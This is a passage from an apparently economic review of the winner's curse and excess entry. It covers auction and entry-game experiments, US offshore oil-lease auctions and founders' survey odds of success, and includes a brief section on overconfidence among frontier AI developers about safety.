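Average results in these experiments improve as bidders gain experience, but this could be because people learn or because the worst bidders leave. Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006), in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*, tried to measure both effects. They invited 251 people, mostly students, to two sessions a week apart, with six bidders in each auction and signals within $15 of the true value. The average result per auction improved from a loss of $2.47 in the first week to a profit of $0.75 in the second. But 37% of the participants went bankrupt in the first week, and only 61% of those came back, compared with 75% of participants overall.

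Casari and colleagues gave some randomly chosen participants more starting cash. They also gave some a strong reason to return by holding back a $20 fee and half of their first-week earnings until the second session. About 46% of participants on the usual terms went bankrupt in the first week, compared with 20% of those given the most cash.

The extra cash let people learn from their mistakes. Beginners needed to subtract $10.71 from their signals to break even. Women overbid more than men at first, for reasons the researchers could not establish, but then learned faster. Among women with ample cash who were studying neither business nor science, the estimated subtraction rose from $3.92 in the first auction to $10.42 in the thirtieth. Among similar women with less cash, it rose only from $6.37 to $8.44, because many of those with the most to learn had already gone bankrupt. Ordinary experiments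 therefore underestimate how much a beginner with enough cash can learn in one session.

Bidders' apparent improvement between sessions overstates how much they learned, however, because weaker bidders tended to stay away. When participants had only the usual reasons to return, this accounted for a little over 60% of the improvement among women and 75% or more among men. So an industry's surviving firms may bid sensibly even though few people in them learned to, because the firms that overbid early on lost money and closed. Newcomers may go on making the same mistakes. Dyer and colleagues expect the curse to be worst when a market is new or its participants change often.

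People may also learn only narrow lessons. The experienced bidders who began losing money when their groups grew had not learned the underlying principle. Knowing about the curse isn't always enough to avoid it. Casari and colleagues describe an MBA student who asked on arrival whether this was the winner's curse experiment and went bankrupt in the fifth auction. Even the very experienced bidders in the table earned only about half the equilibrium profit in groups of four and a fifth in groups of seven.

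### From students to companies

A company bidding for an oil lease has far more at stake than a student with $10. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but in the company-buying exercise that Thaler describes, paying people for good results lowered their offers only slightly. Companies can also hire specialists and pool several estimates. Bazerman and Samuelson expected teams that did so to be less prone to the curse, but they did not test this.

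Advisers can make matters worse if they want the company to win. Kagel heard from a geologist at a large oil company that when the bidding department began bidding further below the geologists' estimates and won few leases, the geologists raised their estimates, because without leases they could not drill. Companies also get poorer feedback than laboratory bidders, who learn the true value within minutes. Company staff may have changed jobs before anyone knows whether a lease was worth the price. For these reasons Kagel and Levin think companies may learn more slowly than students do. Finding out what oil companies actually earned on their leases requires records of real sales.

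The experiments provide even less evidence about who would enter a risky industry. Most assign participants to an auction and give them estimates, so nobody decides whether to enter. Cox, Dinkin and Swarthout (2001), in *Endogenous Entry and Exit in Common Value Auctions*, did let participants choose between bidding and a safe income. But bidders received their estimates of the prize only after entering, so a high estimate could not have led them to enter.

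Casari and colleagues found one hint of sorting by disposition. Among beginners with ample cash, economics and business students subtracted almost $3 less from their signals than students of most other subjects, even after allowing for differences in test scores. First-year and more advanced students showed the same pattern, so the researchers attributed it to the kind of people who choose these subjects and not to what they are taught. Among participants with less cash, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance. All participants received random signals, so the economics and business students' higher bids reflect aggressive bidding or poor reasoning about what winning means, and not necessarily a more optimistic view of the prize.

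## Laboratory entry games: does confidence in one's own skill cause excess entry?

In an entry game, people decide whether to compete. A market has excess entry when it has so many entrants that their total profit is negative. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, designed the best-known entry game to test whether people crowd into markets because they overrate their own skill. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, describe the game's rules and results and report their attempt to replicate it.

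Players were in groups of 12 to 16, and each started a round with $10. The experimenter announced the market's capacity, c, which was two, four, six or eight, and everyone decided at the same time whether to enter. Players who stayed out kept their $10. The c highest-ranked entrants shared a profit of $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With a capacity of four, the winners earned $20, $15, $10 and $5.

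If E players enter, and E is at least c, their total profit is

50 − 10 × (E − c),

which is zero when E equals c + 5. With a capacity of four, nine entrants break even as a group, and a tenth leaves the group with a loss of $10. Since each loser costs the group exactly $10, a round has excess entry when more than five entrants lose.

Each group played 12 rounds in which chance set the ranks and 12 in which skill did. Skill meant performance on puzzles or a quiz about sports and current events, which players completed only after making all their entry decisions. The chance rounds show how readily the same people gamble when skill is irrelevant. Entry in those rounds also reflects optimism about luck, which Heger and Papageorge's jar experiment separated from overconfidence. The difference in entry between the two kinds of rounds should therefore mostly reflect how players see their own skill.

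The recruitment notice for four of the eight sessions said that pay would depend on performance on sports and current-events trivia, which gave sports fans a reason to sign up. The notice for the other four sessions did not mention this.

In the sessions without notice, entrants made an average total profit of $19.79 per round when chance set the ranks and $10.83 when skill did. Ranking by skill therefore drew in about one more losing entrant per round, but the entrants as a group still made money. In the sessions with notice, they made an average of $13.96 in the chance rounds and lost an average of $13.13 in the skill rounds. Only the skill rounds with notice had excess entry on average, with more than six losers in a typical round.

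### What the players expected

Camerer and Lovallo had players forecast the number of entrants in each round, to check whether these players entered because they thought few others would. Most players' forecasts were unbiased. Someone who expects ten entrants in a market with a capacity of four expects the average entrant to lose $1. If she enters anyway to make money, she must think she will do better than the average entrant. The players apparently expected a profit for themselves and a loss for the others.

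Camerer and Lovallo attribute the larger effect in the sessions with notice to reference group neglect, in which people forget that their rivals also chose to come. A man who answers the notice may be right that he knows more about sports than most people. But the others in the room answered the same notice, probably for the same reason, so he should expect to be about average among them. His mistake resembles the winner's curse, except that he overlooks what his rivals' presence implies about their skill.

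Another experiment gave a similar result. In *Market Entry Decisions* (2008), Bolger, Pulford and Colman had 96 people play 24 rounds of a game in which they decided whether to open restaurants. When success depended on skill, confident players tended to enter markets that were too small for them, according to Live Science's *Overconfidence Ensures Failure in Business*.

### Attempts to repeat the result

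Six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions, including all four with notice, had only male players. Danková and Servátka ran the game twice with equal numbers of men and women. Their first experiment, with 118 people in New Zealand, followed the original closely but used mazes instead of puzzles. The second, with 112 people in the Czech Republic, used an addition task on which men and women usually do equally well. The table shows the average number of entrants who lost money in each round, calculated from the reported profits. An average above five means excess entry.

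| Experiment | Recruitment | Losers when chance sets ranks | Losers when skill sets ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Without notice | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Original | With notice | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| New Zealand | Without notice | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| New Zealand | With notice | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Czech Republic | Without notice | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Czech Republic | With notice | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Neither new experiment had excess entry on average in any condition. Betting on skill reduced total profit by about $3 per round in New Zealand and by an equivalent amount in the Czech Republic, compared with about $18 in the original. Both new reductions could be due to chance. If rounds are treated as independent, the New Zealand results are compatible with anything from an increase of $2 to a reduction of $8. The true range is wider because the same people made decisions in every round, but an effect as large as the original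 looks unlikely in this population. The original's very strong statistical results have the same problem, since they also treat rounds as independent.

In New Zealand the notice lowered entry. Women entered in 43% of their decisions without notice and 27% with it, while men's rate rose from 45% to 48%, which could be due to chance. Danková and Servátka think the women acted sensibly, because the women who answered the notice did worse on the sports quiz than the men who did. In the Czech experiment, where neither sex had an advantage, the notice had no clear effect. An earlier version of *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, which describes a single experiment, calls the result a partial replication. The 2019 version, which covers both experiments, says the main finding did not replicate.

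The presence of women does not fully explain the failure to replicate the original result. In both experiments, the effect of betting on skill was about the same for men as for women, so the men alone did not reproduce it either. The men might have behaved differently in an all-male group, but neither experiment tested this.

Another possible explanation is that the notice did not bring stronger rivals to the New Zealand sessions. People who came with notice did no better on the quiz than those who came without it, so players who forgot how their rivals had been recruited would have made little error. Camerer and Lovallo did not report their players' scores, so we can't tell whether their notice attracted experts.

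### A taste for betting on oneself

People who enter more readily when skill decides the outcome may simply prefer such contests. *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry* describes an experiment that separated overconfidence from attitudes to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the odds. Overconfidence increased entry only in markets where skill mattered. In those markets people also sought out ambiguity, however confident they were, and this increased entry further. The gap between skill rounds and chance rounds in Camerer and Lovallo's game could therefore reflect both overconfidence and a preference for ambiguity.

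Protte found similar evidence when participants voted on whether to award a bonus by test or by lottery. Of those who expected to beat the group's average score, 87% voted for the test. But so did 41% of those who expected to score no better than average, although the lottery gave them at least as good a chance of winning the bonus.

Protte also measured how participants felt about lotteries with unknown odds. Most disliked them, and there was no clear difference between those who had voted for the test and those who had voted for the lottery. These results don't rule out a taste for ambiguity in contests of skill, since someone may dislike unknown odds in a game of chance but enjoy them in a test of her own ability.

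### Many failures without overconfidence

Hogarth and Karelaia raise a more basic objection in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*. If people know their own skill only roughly, many entrants will fail even if people are not overconfident on average.

Suppose that 20 of 100 potential founders have the skill to succeed in some market, and that each gets a hint about her own skill that is right 80% of the time. Sixteen skilled people and sixteen unskilled ones get an encouraging hint. If these 32 enter, half of them fail. But if success pays $30,000 and failure costs $10,000, entering after an encouraging hint is worth $10,000 on average, and a founder who gets that hint and puts her chances at 50% is right. The other four skilled people get a discouraging hint and stay out, so their missed successes won't appear in business records, although the sixteen failures will.

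Hogarth and Karelaia's model is a continuous version of this. A person's true skill, Y, and her estimate of it, X, each follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and their correlation is ρ. Entry costs K. An entrant receives Y − y* if her skill exceeds a threshold, y*, and nothing otherwise. A person who cares only about average profit enters if her expected payment, given her estimate, is greater than K.

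If ρ is 0.6, K is 0.1 and the threshold is one standard deviation above average skill, about 26% of people enter, and 62% of them fall short of the threshold. About 37% of those with enough skill stay out. Entrants still profit on average. Their estimates of their skill average 1.24 and their true skill only 0.74, so a researcher comparing the two would call them overconfident, even though they allowed for errors in their estimates when deciding. This is selection on error, as in the optimizer's curse. Cain, Moore and Haran, whose experiments are described below, likewise write that selecting on confidence "automatically selects on overconfidence".

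Hogarth and Karelaia show that failures occur even if everyone is underconfident, so a high failure rate is poor evidence of overconfidence. This matters for interpreting the records of real founders. But they count any failed entrant as excess entry. In the example of the 32 founders, half the entrants fail, yet total profit is $320,000, so the market could support them all. Their argument does not explain why entrants as a group would lose money.

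They also apply the argument to Camerer and Lovallo's game. They say that when a market is small and failure is costly, more people should enter if they have a rough idea of their skill than if they have none, so extra entry in the skill rounds need not reflect overconfidence. But their model fits the game poorly, because success in the model depends on a fixed threshold, while success in the game depends on who else enters. If players knew everyone's rank perfectly, only the top c would enter, and they would earn the full $50. If players knew nothing about their ranks, up to c + 5 could enter before the average entrant lost money. So better self-knowledge should, if anything, reduce entry by players who care only about average profit.

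Unbiased errors also cannot explain the average loss of $13.13 in the skill rounds with notice. Players who reason correctly from rough estimates enter only when they expect at least to break even, so as a group they should not lose money over many rounds. Either these players misjudged their chances or they enjoyed the contest enough to accept losing money. This loss is therefore the strongest evidence of overconfidence in the original experiment, but it comes from only four sessions, and neither later experiment reproduced it.

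### Easy and hard markets

Confidence also depends on how difficult the task looks. Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What Competition?*, studied founders, professionals who had considered founding a firm but had not, and players in an entry experiment. All three groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid little attention to how strong the competition was. Collins reports that in the experiment too many people entered when the industry looked easy and too few when it looked hard.

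Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, ran two experiments with 160 people each. In the first, everyone took an easy quiz and a hard one, then chose which to compete on for a prize of $45 or $90. The prize was awarded by a draw, and people who ranked higher among their competitors got more tickets. Two-thirds chose the easy quiz. Doubling its prize should have attracted many more people but made hardly any difference. A place in the easy contest was worth $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 in the hard one, and 74 of the 107 people who chose the easy quiz would have done better to switch.

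These people had expected many others to choose the easy quiz. On average, players predicted that 59% would. They chose it because they thought they had done better on it than other people, even though they underestimated their own scores.

In the second experiment, players choosing between an easy and a hard ten-question quiz could also decline to compete and take a 10% chance of winning $15. Only 15% declined, while 64% chose the easy quiz and 21% the hard one.

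| Average number of correct answers | People who chose the easy quiz, on that quiz | People who chose the hard quiz, on that quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Their actual score | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Their estimate of their own score | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Their estimate of the average score | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Actual average of all 160 players | 7.3 | 1.9 |

People who chose the easy quiz thought they were 0.6 points better than average but were only 0.1 points better, even though they underestimated their own scores. Those who chose the hard quiz were right that they were slightly better than average, but they thought they had answered more than five questions correctly when they had answered only about two. The first experiment shows the same pattern, with a smaller overestimate on the hard quiz.

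This helps explain how founders can stay confident in difficult industries. People who think they are worse than average at a hard task stay away, leaving the minority who think they are better, sometimes correctly. In the second experiment, the 33 people who chose the hard quiz overestimated their scores on it by 3.0 points, compared with about 2.1 for the others. It looks as if people who overrated their own performance were more likely to choose the hard quiz, but in the first experiment the corresponding difference was small enough to be due to chance. Cain and colleagues found that in both experiments people's beliefs about their relative standing predicted their choice of quiz better than their beliefs about their own scores did.

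Half the players in the second experiment had to estimate other people's scores and choices before making their own. This made no difference, as 65% of them chose the easy quiz, compared with 64% of the other players. Cain and colleagues conclude that people do think about their rivals but underrate them. If so, telling a founder to consider the competition will not help unless she also gets better information about it. Experience may not help much either, since in an earlier experiment that Cain and colleagues mention, people kept crowding into easy contests through twelve rounds with full feedback.

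They also looked for the pattern in real industries. They asked 277 people at an American university how well they understood what it takes to run a business in various industries, and compared the answers with the rate at which new firms started. The ten industries people felt they understood best, which included food stores and gift shops, averaged 568 new firms a year for every 10,000 existing ones. The ten they felt they understood least, which included metal mining and forestry, averaged 271. This fits the experiments, but it does not show that the better-understood industries had excess entry, because a growing industry may have room for many new firms. People may also feel they understand an industry because so many firms enter it.

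Protte's results at first appear to contradict the pattern. In Hoelzl and Rustichini's original voting experiment, only 39% of people chose to have a bonus depend on a difficult vocabulary test when real money was at stake. The majority preferred a die roll, which suggests they expected to do worse than others. Protte repeated this condition online in late 2024 with word analogies, and 74% chose the test. The original die roll let the number of winners vary, while the test always rewarded half the group. Protte therefore also tried a lottery with a fixed number of winners, but 72% still chose the test.

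However, Protte's test was probably easier. People answered about 13 of the 20 questions correctly, compared with about 7 on the original's difficult test and 16 on its easy one. Before voting, they had tried three sample questions and answered 2.3 correctly on average. The share who voted for the test rose from 10% among those who got none right to 83% among those who got all three right. Early successes may have made people feel they were good at the test, although they still rated it as difficult. The sample questions had no time limit, so some people may also have looked up the answers.

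### Which kind of market is frontier AI?

Whether overconfidence causes excess entry into frontier AI may depend on how hard the task looks to the company deciding. Training a frontier model probably looks very hard to most companies. If so, the experiments suggest that few will enter, and that most of those will be right to think they are better at it than the average company. A developer that has already trained several successful models may see the next one as a familiar task. Its managers would be more like the people who chose the easy quiz, and more likely to underrate rivals who have had similar successes.

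Keeping a much more capable system safe looks more like the hard quiz, since nobody has done it before. If so, a developer might be right to think itself more careful than its rivals but still badly overestimate how safe its system will be. In the experiments, overestimating your own score doesn't reduce your winnings, because the prize depends only on rank. Someone who answers two questions correctly and believes she answered five can still win. But a developer safer than all its competitors can still cause a catastrophe if its precautions are not good enough.

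## Oil-lease auctions: what the tracts returned

Since 1954 the US government has auctioned the right to look for oil and gas in federal waters offshore. Its records show every bid, including losing bids, and what each company later drilled and produced. Economists can therefore compare what companies offered for a piece of seabed with what it turned out to be worth.

*Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) describes how the sales worked up to 1970. The government usually offered more than a hundred tracts at once, most of them eight or nine square miles. A company submitted a separate sealed bid for each tract it wanted. The highest bidder normally got the lease and paid its bid at once, whether or not it later found anything. It then had five years to explore and owed the government a sixth of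 the revenue from whatever it produced.

Most of the tracts were wildcat tracts, in areas where nobody had drilled. Companies could not drill before the sale, so they relied on seismic surveys, which use sound waves to map the rock. A survey of about 50 tracts cost $12 million, and typically six companies split the bill and received the same data. Each company interpreted the data itself, dropped at least half the tracts and studied the rest more closely. Their interpretations varied so much that they often pursued different tracts.

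Hendricks and colleagues argue that these leases have nearly a common value, because oil sells for much the same price whoever produces it and exploration costs little compared with the bids. An exploratory well cost about $1 million, whereas the highest bid averaged more than $6 million and the second highest about $3 million (in 1982 dollars). Companies' costs can hardly have differed enough to explain the $3 million gap, so most of it probably came from different opinions about the oil.

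### Three engineers at Atlantic

In the early 1960s the oil company Atlantic Refining won almost every tract it bid for at a sale in the Gulf of Mexico. It had overbid, and its budget was tight for a couple of years. Ed Capen, a geophysicist there, recalls in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* that everyone then tried to fix the problem separately. Geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of finding oil, geophysicists reduced the expected size of the deposits, and a researcher named Bill Campbell took off another 30% or so. At the next sale the company bought nothing. The geologists Kagel heard about did the opposite, raising their estimates after their company stopped winning. Both companies changed their estimates of what lay underground because of auction results, not new geological evidence.

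Campbell and his colleague Bob Clapp then built a computer model that simulated the bidding 20,000 times. From 1967 the company, by then called Atlantic Richfield, used this approach for all its offshore bids. It typically bid about 30% of its estimate of a tract's value, depending on competition and uncertainty. Such a bid would be slightly below the tract's value even if the tract was worth only a third of the estimate.

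Capen, Clapp and Campbell, whose evidence Thaler summarises, published the idea in 1971 and coined the term "winner's curse". They wrote that the industry had earned less in the Gulf since 1950 than it would have from "the local credit union". At a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to only $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a company may feel fine after beating two or three rivals but should feel "Ill" after beating 50, and they advised companies to bid less when they faced more rivals.

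The gaps between bids show that companies disagreed, but not that the winners overpaid. A company can bid twice as much as its nearest rival and still pay half what the tract is worth. Some of the low bids may have come from companies hoping nobody else would bid.

Kagel and Levin report that many economists doubted the engineers' claim, because it implied that companies kept repeating an expensive mistake. A simpler explanation was that oil companies talked about the curse to persuade their rivals to bid less. According to Capen, Atlantic Richfield's head of research called publication "legalized collusion", since the whole industry would gain if everyone lowered their bids. But the company had already used the method for four years, at the risk of losing tracts to higher bidders, which suggests that it believed the argument.

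### Two verdicts on the same leases

Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen (1983), in *The Rate of Return Earned by Lessees under Cash Bonus Bidding*, calculated what companies earned on 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) studied sales from the same years. Thaler describes the methods of both studies. Hendricks and Porter report the average profit found in the 1987 study in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*.

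| | Mead and colleagues | Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,223 leases | 1,056 wildcat tracts |
| Discount rate | 12.5%, including inflation | 5%, after inflation |
| Oil prices | Actual prices | Constant after inflation |
| Average result per lease | Loss of $192,000 | Profit of $1.22 million (1972 dollars) |

Mead and colleagues found that 62% of the leases were dry and another 16% produced something but lost money. A few large discoveries can pay for many dry tracts, so these figures alone don't show that the bidders made a mistake. But Mead and colleagues blamed the poor returns of the first five sales on "excessive enthusiasm for the amount of oil likely to be found".

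The discount rate matters because companies pay for a lease at once and wait years for the income. Suppose a company pays $2.7 million for a lease that brings in $5 million, at constant prices, ten years later. At 5%, that income is worth $3.1 million on the day of the sale, so the company makes about $0.4 million. If inflation is 4%, Mead and colleagues' rate of 12.5% is about 8% in real terms. At that rate the income is worth $2.3 million, and the company loses about $0.4 million.

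The choice of oil prices, by contrast, raises the estimated returns. Oil rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, which nobody bidding in the 1950s and 1960s could have expected. Mead and colleagues included this windfall and still found a loss.

The two teams disagree mainly about how much a company should expect to earn on a risky investment. The leases were a success if 5% after inflation was enough, but probably a mistake if the companies could have earned 8% elsewhere. Neither team knew what the companies had expected to earn, so neither could directly measure whether returns fell short of expectations. The three engineers wrote that the industry was earning less than it had intended, but their employer stood to gain if rivals believed them.

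The industry average also does not show the differences between companies. For each of 18 companies and consortia, Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau calculated the number by which it should have multiplied all its bids to make the most money, if its rivals had bid as before. This multiplier was below one for 12 of the 18, including Texaco, at 0.15. The median was 0.68, so a typical bidder would have made the most by bidding about a third less.

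Some of this could be luck, because a single large discovery can change which multiplier looks best in hindsight. If each company's best multiplier were equally likely to fall above or below one, at least 12 of the 18 would fall below one about one time in eight. Texaco's result is harder to attribute to luck, because Hendricks and colleagues, in a later analysis of largely the same sales, found that its bids exceeded the average value of the tracts it bid on, whatever the size of the bid.

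According to Kagel and Levin, the 1987 study also found average losses on tracts that attracted seven or more bids. This resembles the laboratory auctions in which bidders began to lose money as their groups grew. But Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau preferred a different explanation, that because most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, a company that allowed correctly for the usual number of rivals would still have bid too much on an unusually popular tract.

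### Tracts they bid on and tracts they won

Hendricks and colleagues looked for the winner's curse by comparing tracts that companies bid on with tracts that they won. Their data covered 1,260 wildcat tracts that received bids between 1954 and 1970. They estimated each tract's value by pricing its production up to 1991 at the oil price on the day of the sale, subtracting drilling costs and royalties, and discounting at 5%.

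The tracts that large companies won with bids of $1 million were worth less, on average, than all the tracts on which they bid that amount. The difference was about $2 million where up to six large companies were interested in the area, and about $5 million where seven or more were. Averaged over bids of all sizes, the differences were $2.7 million and $6.1 million. At any given bid, a company tended to win the poorer tracts, because a rival was more likely to have seen promising signs on the better ones and bid more.

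This is good evidence of selection on error in a real market, but it does not show that the winners were fooled. Hendricks and colleagues conclude that most of these companies allowed for this difference. Kagel and Levin point out that theorists often call it the winner's curse even when bidders fully allow for it.

| Large companies interested in the area | Tracts | Average highest bid ($ million) | Average later value ($ million) |
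|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 501 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 7 or more | 752 | 8.5 | 12.1 |

Before survey costs, the average profit was about $5.2 million on the less contested tracts and $3.6 million on the more contested ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Companies that ignored the winner's curse would have done much worse where they had more rivals. For bids of every size, the large companies as a group also paid less than the average value of the tracts they won. Hendricks and colleagues tested and rejected a model in which companies correctly judge their chances of winning but ignore what winning implies about a tract's value.

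On tracts with more competition, the companies' bids were close to equilibrium, except for very small and very large bids. On tracts with less competition, they bid too much whenever they bid well above $1 million, apparently because they overestimated the tracts' value. In the laboratory, by contrast, people did worst when they faced many rivals.

The companies may have coped better with competition because they could anticipate it. Each employed scouts to watch which rivals were surveying an area. Rivals could hide only which tracts they had rejected, and sometimes paid to survey tracts they did not want to mislead the scouts. A company could therefore allow for the number of rivals in an area, but not for unexpectedly many bidders on one tract. This may be why the 1987 study, which counted actual bids, found losses on crowded tracts, while the later study, which counted interested companies,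 did not.

The later study's profit figures depend on its 5% discount rate. A rate of 8% would cut the value of income ten years away by about a quarter, which could remove most or all of the average profit on the more contested tracts. The comparison between tracts bid on and tracts won is less sensitive to the rate, because a higher rate lowers the value of both groups. The companies' original estimates remain private, so Hendricks and colleagues had to assume that the estimates were right on average in order to reconstruct how companies turned them into bids. They could therefore show that companies bid cautiously, but not whether the companies' geologists were optimistic.

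### Testing whether the value was common

Won tracts could also be worth less than other tracts with the same bid if each company had its own private value for a tract, for example because its costs differed. *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry in U.S. Offshore Oil Lease* (Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna, 2018) tests whether values were private or common, using more than 2,500 auctions held between 1954 and 1983. If the value is common, a company with a given estimate should consider the tract worth less when it wins against more rivals, whereas the number of rivals should make no difference if values are private.

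The test is difficult because promising tracts attract more bidders, which can hide this effect. Compiani and colleagues therefore used differences in how many companies owned neighbouring leases. These companies could assess a tract more cheaply, so having more of them increased the number of bidders for reasons unrelated to the tract's hidden quality. After allowing for hidden quality, the researchers found evidence of common values that would arise only about 2% of the time if values were private. An analysis that ignored hidden quality found no sign of common values. The method assumes equilibrium bidding, which the data could have contradicted but did not.

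The results also qualify the engineers' advice to bid less against more rivals. For a given private estimate of a tract's value, bids rose as the number of bidders went from two to six, and the slight fall at seven could be due to chance. In AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Kagel tells oil companies to bid further below their estimates once they have more than two or three rivals. These results suggest that bids start to fall only with more rivals than that, if they fall at all.

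After accounting for year and tract quality, Compiani and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.13 between two companies' bids on the same tract. Although companies often used the same seismic data, they judged each tract largely independently, which makes selection on error stronger. A mistake that all the companies shared would not show up in this correlation, because it would look like a difference between tracts or years.

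### Bidding against a neighbour

Hendricks and Porter studied drainage tracts, which lie next to a tract where a company has already found oil or gas. That company knows far more than other bidders because it has drilled next door. An outsider who outbids it has reason to worry that they may have overpaid, like the buyer in the company-buying exercise.

The outsiders roughly broke even, which was better than most of the MBA students did in that exercise. They lost money on tracts where no neighbour bid, presumably because the neighbours had better information and stayed out, and made money on tracts where they outbid a neighbour. The neighbours kept about 44% of the value of the drainage tracts.

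Outsiders had reason to bid even though neighbours knew more about the tracts. If all outsiders had stayed away, a neighbour could have bid the minimum for a valuable tract, and an outsider could then have made money by bidding slightly more. In equilibrium, outsiders bid just often enough to keep the neighbour from bidding too low, and break even on average. At least one outsider bid in 69% of the auctions. Outsiders did break even against their better-informed rivals, which is some of the strongest evidence that companies understood the winner's curse.

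### Record bids, then a collapse

Haile, Hendricks and Porter (2010) found in *Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding* that bids reached a record in 1980–1982 and then collapsed. They used a 5% discount rate and the price of oil on the day of each sale. Steady learning from the engineers' paper should instead have made companies bid more cautiously during the 1970s.

| Years of sale | Average winning bid ($ million, 1982 dollars) | Average profit per lease ($ million, 1982 dollars) |
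|---|---|---|
| 1954–1972 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1980–1982 | 16.9 | −12.3 |
| 1983–1987 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 1988–1992 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Companies paid an average of $16.9 million for the leases of 1980–1982, which were worth an average of only about $4.6 million to them after royalties. Oil prices then fell, so the actual losses were even larger. Haile and colleagues think companies bid so much because they expected already high oil prices to rise further.

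Bidders mostly shared this error. On tracts with at least two bids, the runner-up bid 44% less than the winner on average. The winners would still have lost about $5 million per lease if they had paid 44% less, so many of the losing bidders must have been too optimistic too. Bid shading, or bidding below one's own estimate of a tract's value, protects a company from overpaying when its estimate is higher than its rivals', but not when they all believe the same inflated oil-price forecast.

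Until 1983, the government chose which tracts to sell from those that companies nominated. It then switched to area-wide leasing, which offered nearly all available tracts in a region at every sale. The number of tracts offered in the Gulf rose from about 7,200 between 1954 and 1982 to 242,000 between 1983 and 2006. Among tracts that received any bids, the average number of bids fell from 3.2 to 1.3.

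Bidders therefore had fewer rivals on each tract, but this cannot fully explain why bids fell, because the average offer from a sole bidder also fell, from $2.9 million before 1980 to $0.3 million in 1988–1992. Average bids on tracts with five to nine bidders fell by about 90% too. Over the longer run, poorer tracts explain much of the decline. Between 1954–1972 and 1988–1992, the average winning bid fell by 94%, and the average value of a lease, including the government's share, fell by 88%.

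Tract quality explains much less of the initial drop. Leases sold in 1983–1987 were worth only 23% less than those sold in 1954–1972, but companies paid 71% less for them. The large increase in the number of tracts offered is a likely cause, since a company that lost one could easily bid for another. The end of nominations may also have made companies more cautious, because a tract's presence in a sale no longer meant that somebody thought it was valuable. But companies had also just lost a great deal of money, so we cannot use the timing to separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of those losses. BOEM, the federal agency that manages offshore leasing, says people still dispute whether area-wide leasing reduced competition and revenue.

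Haile and colleagues also consider collusion, which may have become easier as more of the tracts on sale lay next to existing leases, but they do not settle the question. Better information could also have helped. Fewer than 5% of new Gulf wells relied on three-dimensional seismic data in 1989, but 80% did by 1996. If this had made companies agree more about each tract's value, the gap between the top two bids should have shrunk. But the runner-up still bid 48% less than the winner on average in 1998–2002.

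Walls's *Winner's curse* found a similar gap in deep-water sales since 2010, with winners paying slightly more than double the next bid on average. In 2012 the Norwegian company Statoil outbid its nearest rival for one tract by $126 million. Walls treats these gaps as overbidding, but without knowing the tracts' value we can conclude only that companies still disagree about what tracts are worth.

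### How companies could correct themselves

Oil companies had many chances to learn. The 18 bidders in the 1987 study averaged 225 bids each. The government also announced every bid on the day of the sale, so a company learned at once if it had offered twice as much as anyone else.

Learning from profits was much harder. Capen says that five to ten years often passed before anyone knew how a lease had turned out, and by then the managers responsible had moved on. Luck also obscured the results. The average profit of $1.22 million in the 1987 study has a standard error of $0.5 million across 1,056 tracts, which implies a standard deviation of about $16 million. A company with 100 leases could therefore estimate its average profit per lease only to within about $3 million, which is more than the average winning bid of $2.7 million. It could have overpaid substantially for years and been unable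 to prove it from its own accounts. This may be why Atlantic needed a simulation as well as experience.

Companies could also correct their errors by pooling estimates. Any of them could bid together until late 1975, when the government banned partnerships among the eight largest producers. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003) finds that fear of the winner's curse can prevent such partnerships from forming on marginal tracts.

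Of the four tests set out at the beginning, the lease evidence is clearest on selection. Winners bid well above their rivals, and the tracts they won were worth less than others on which companies had bid the same amount. Companies with higher estimates bid more, so a high estimate also helps to cause the win. It is harder to tell whether the estimates were higher than the facts justified, because companies have kept them private. Whether winners lost money on average depends on the discount rate, but most large companies bid low enough to profit at 5%, so the selection of high estimates did not have to lead to losses. The main exceptions are Texaco and the sales of 1980–1982. Texaco overbid repeatedly, as one would expect from sorting by disposition, and in 1980–1982 nearly the whole industry seems to have been wrong about the price of oil.

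## Founders and inventors: surveys and business records

Oil companies keep their estimates private, but founders will usually tell researchers how they expect their businesses to do. In *Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) asked 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners for the odds that their business would succeed. The average answer was 8.1 out of 10. Eighty-one percent gave odds of at least 7 out of 10, and a third said success was certain. When asked about "any business like yours", they gave average odds of 5.9, and only 39% said 7 or more.

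Well-prepared owners were hardly more confident than others. Cooper and colleagues found that nine characteristics linked to success in earlier research, such as education, experience and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds of success that owners gave.

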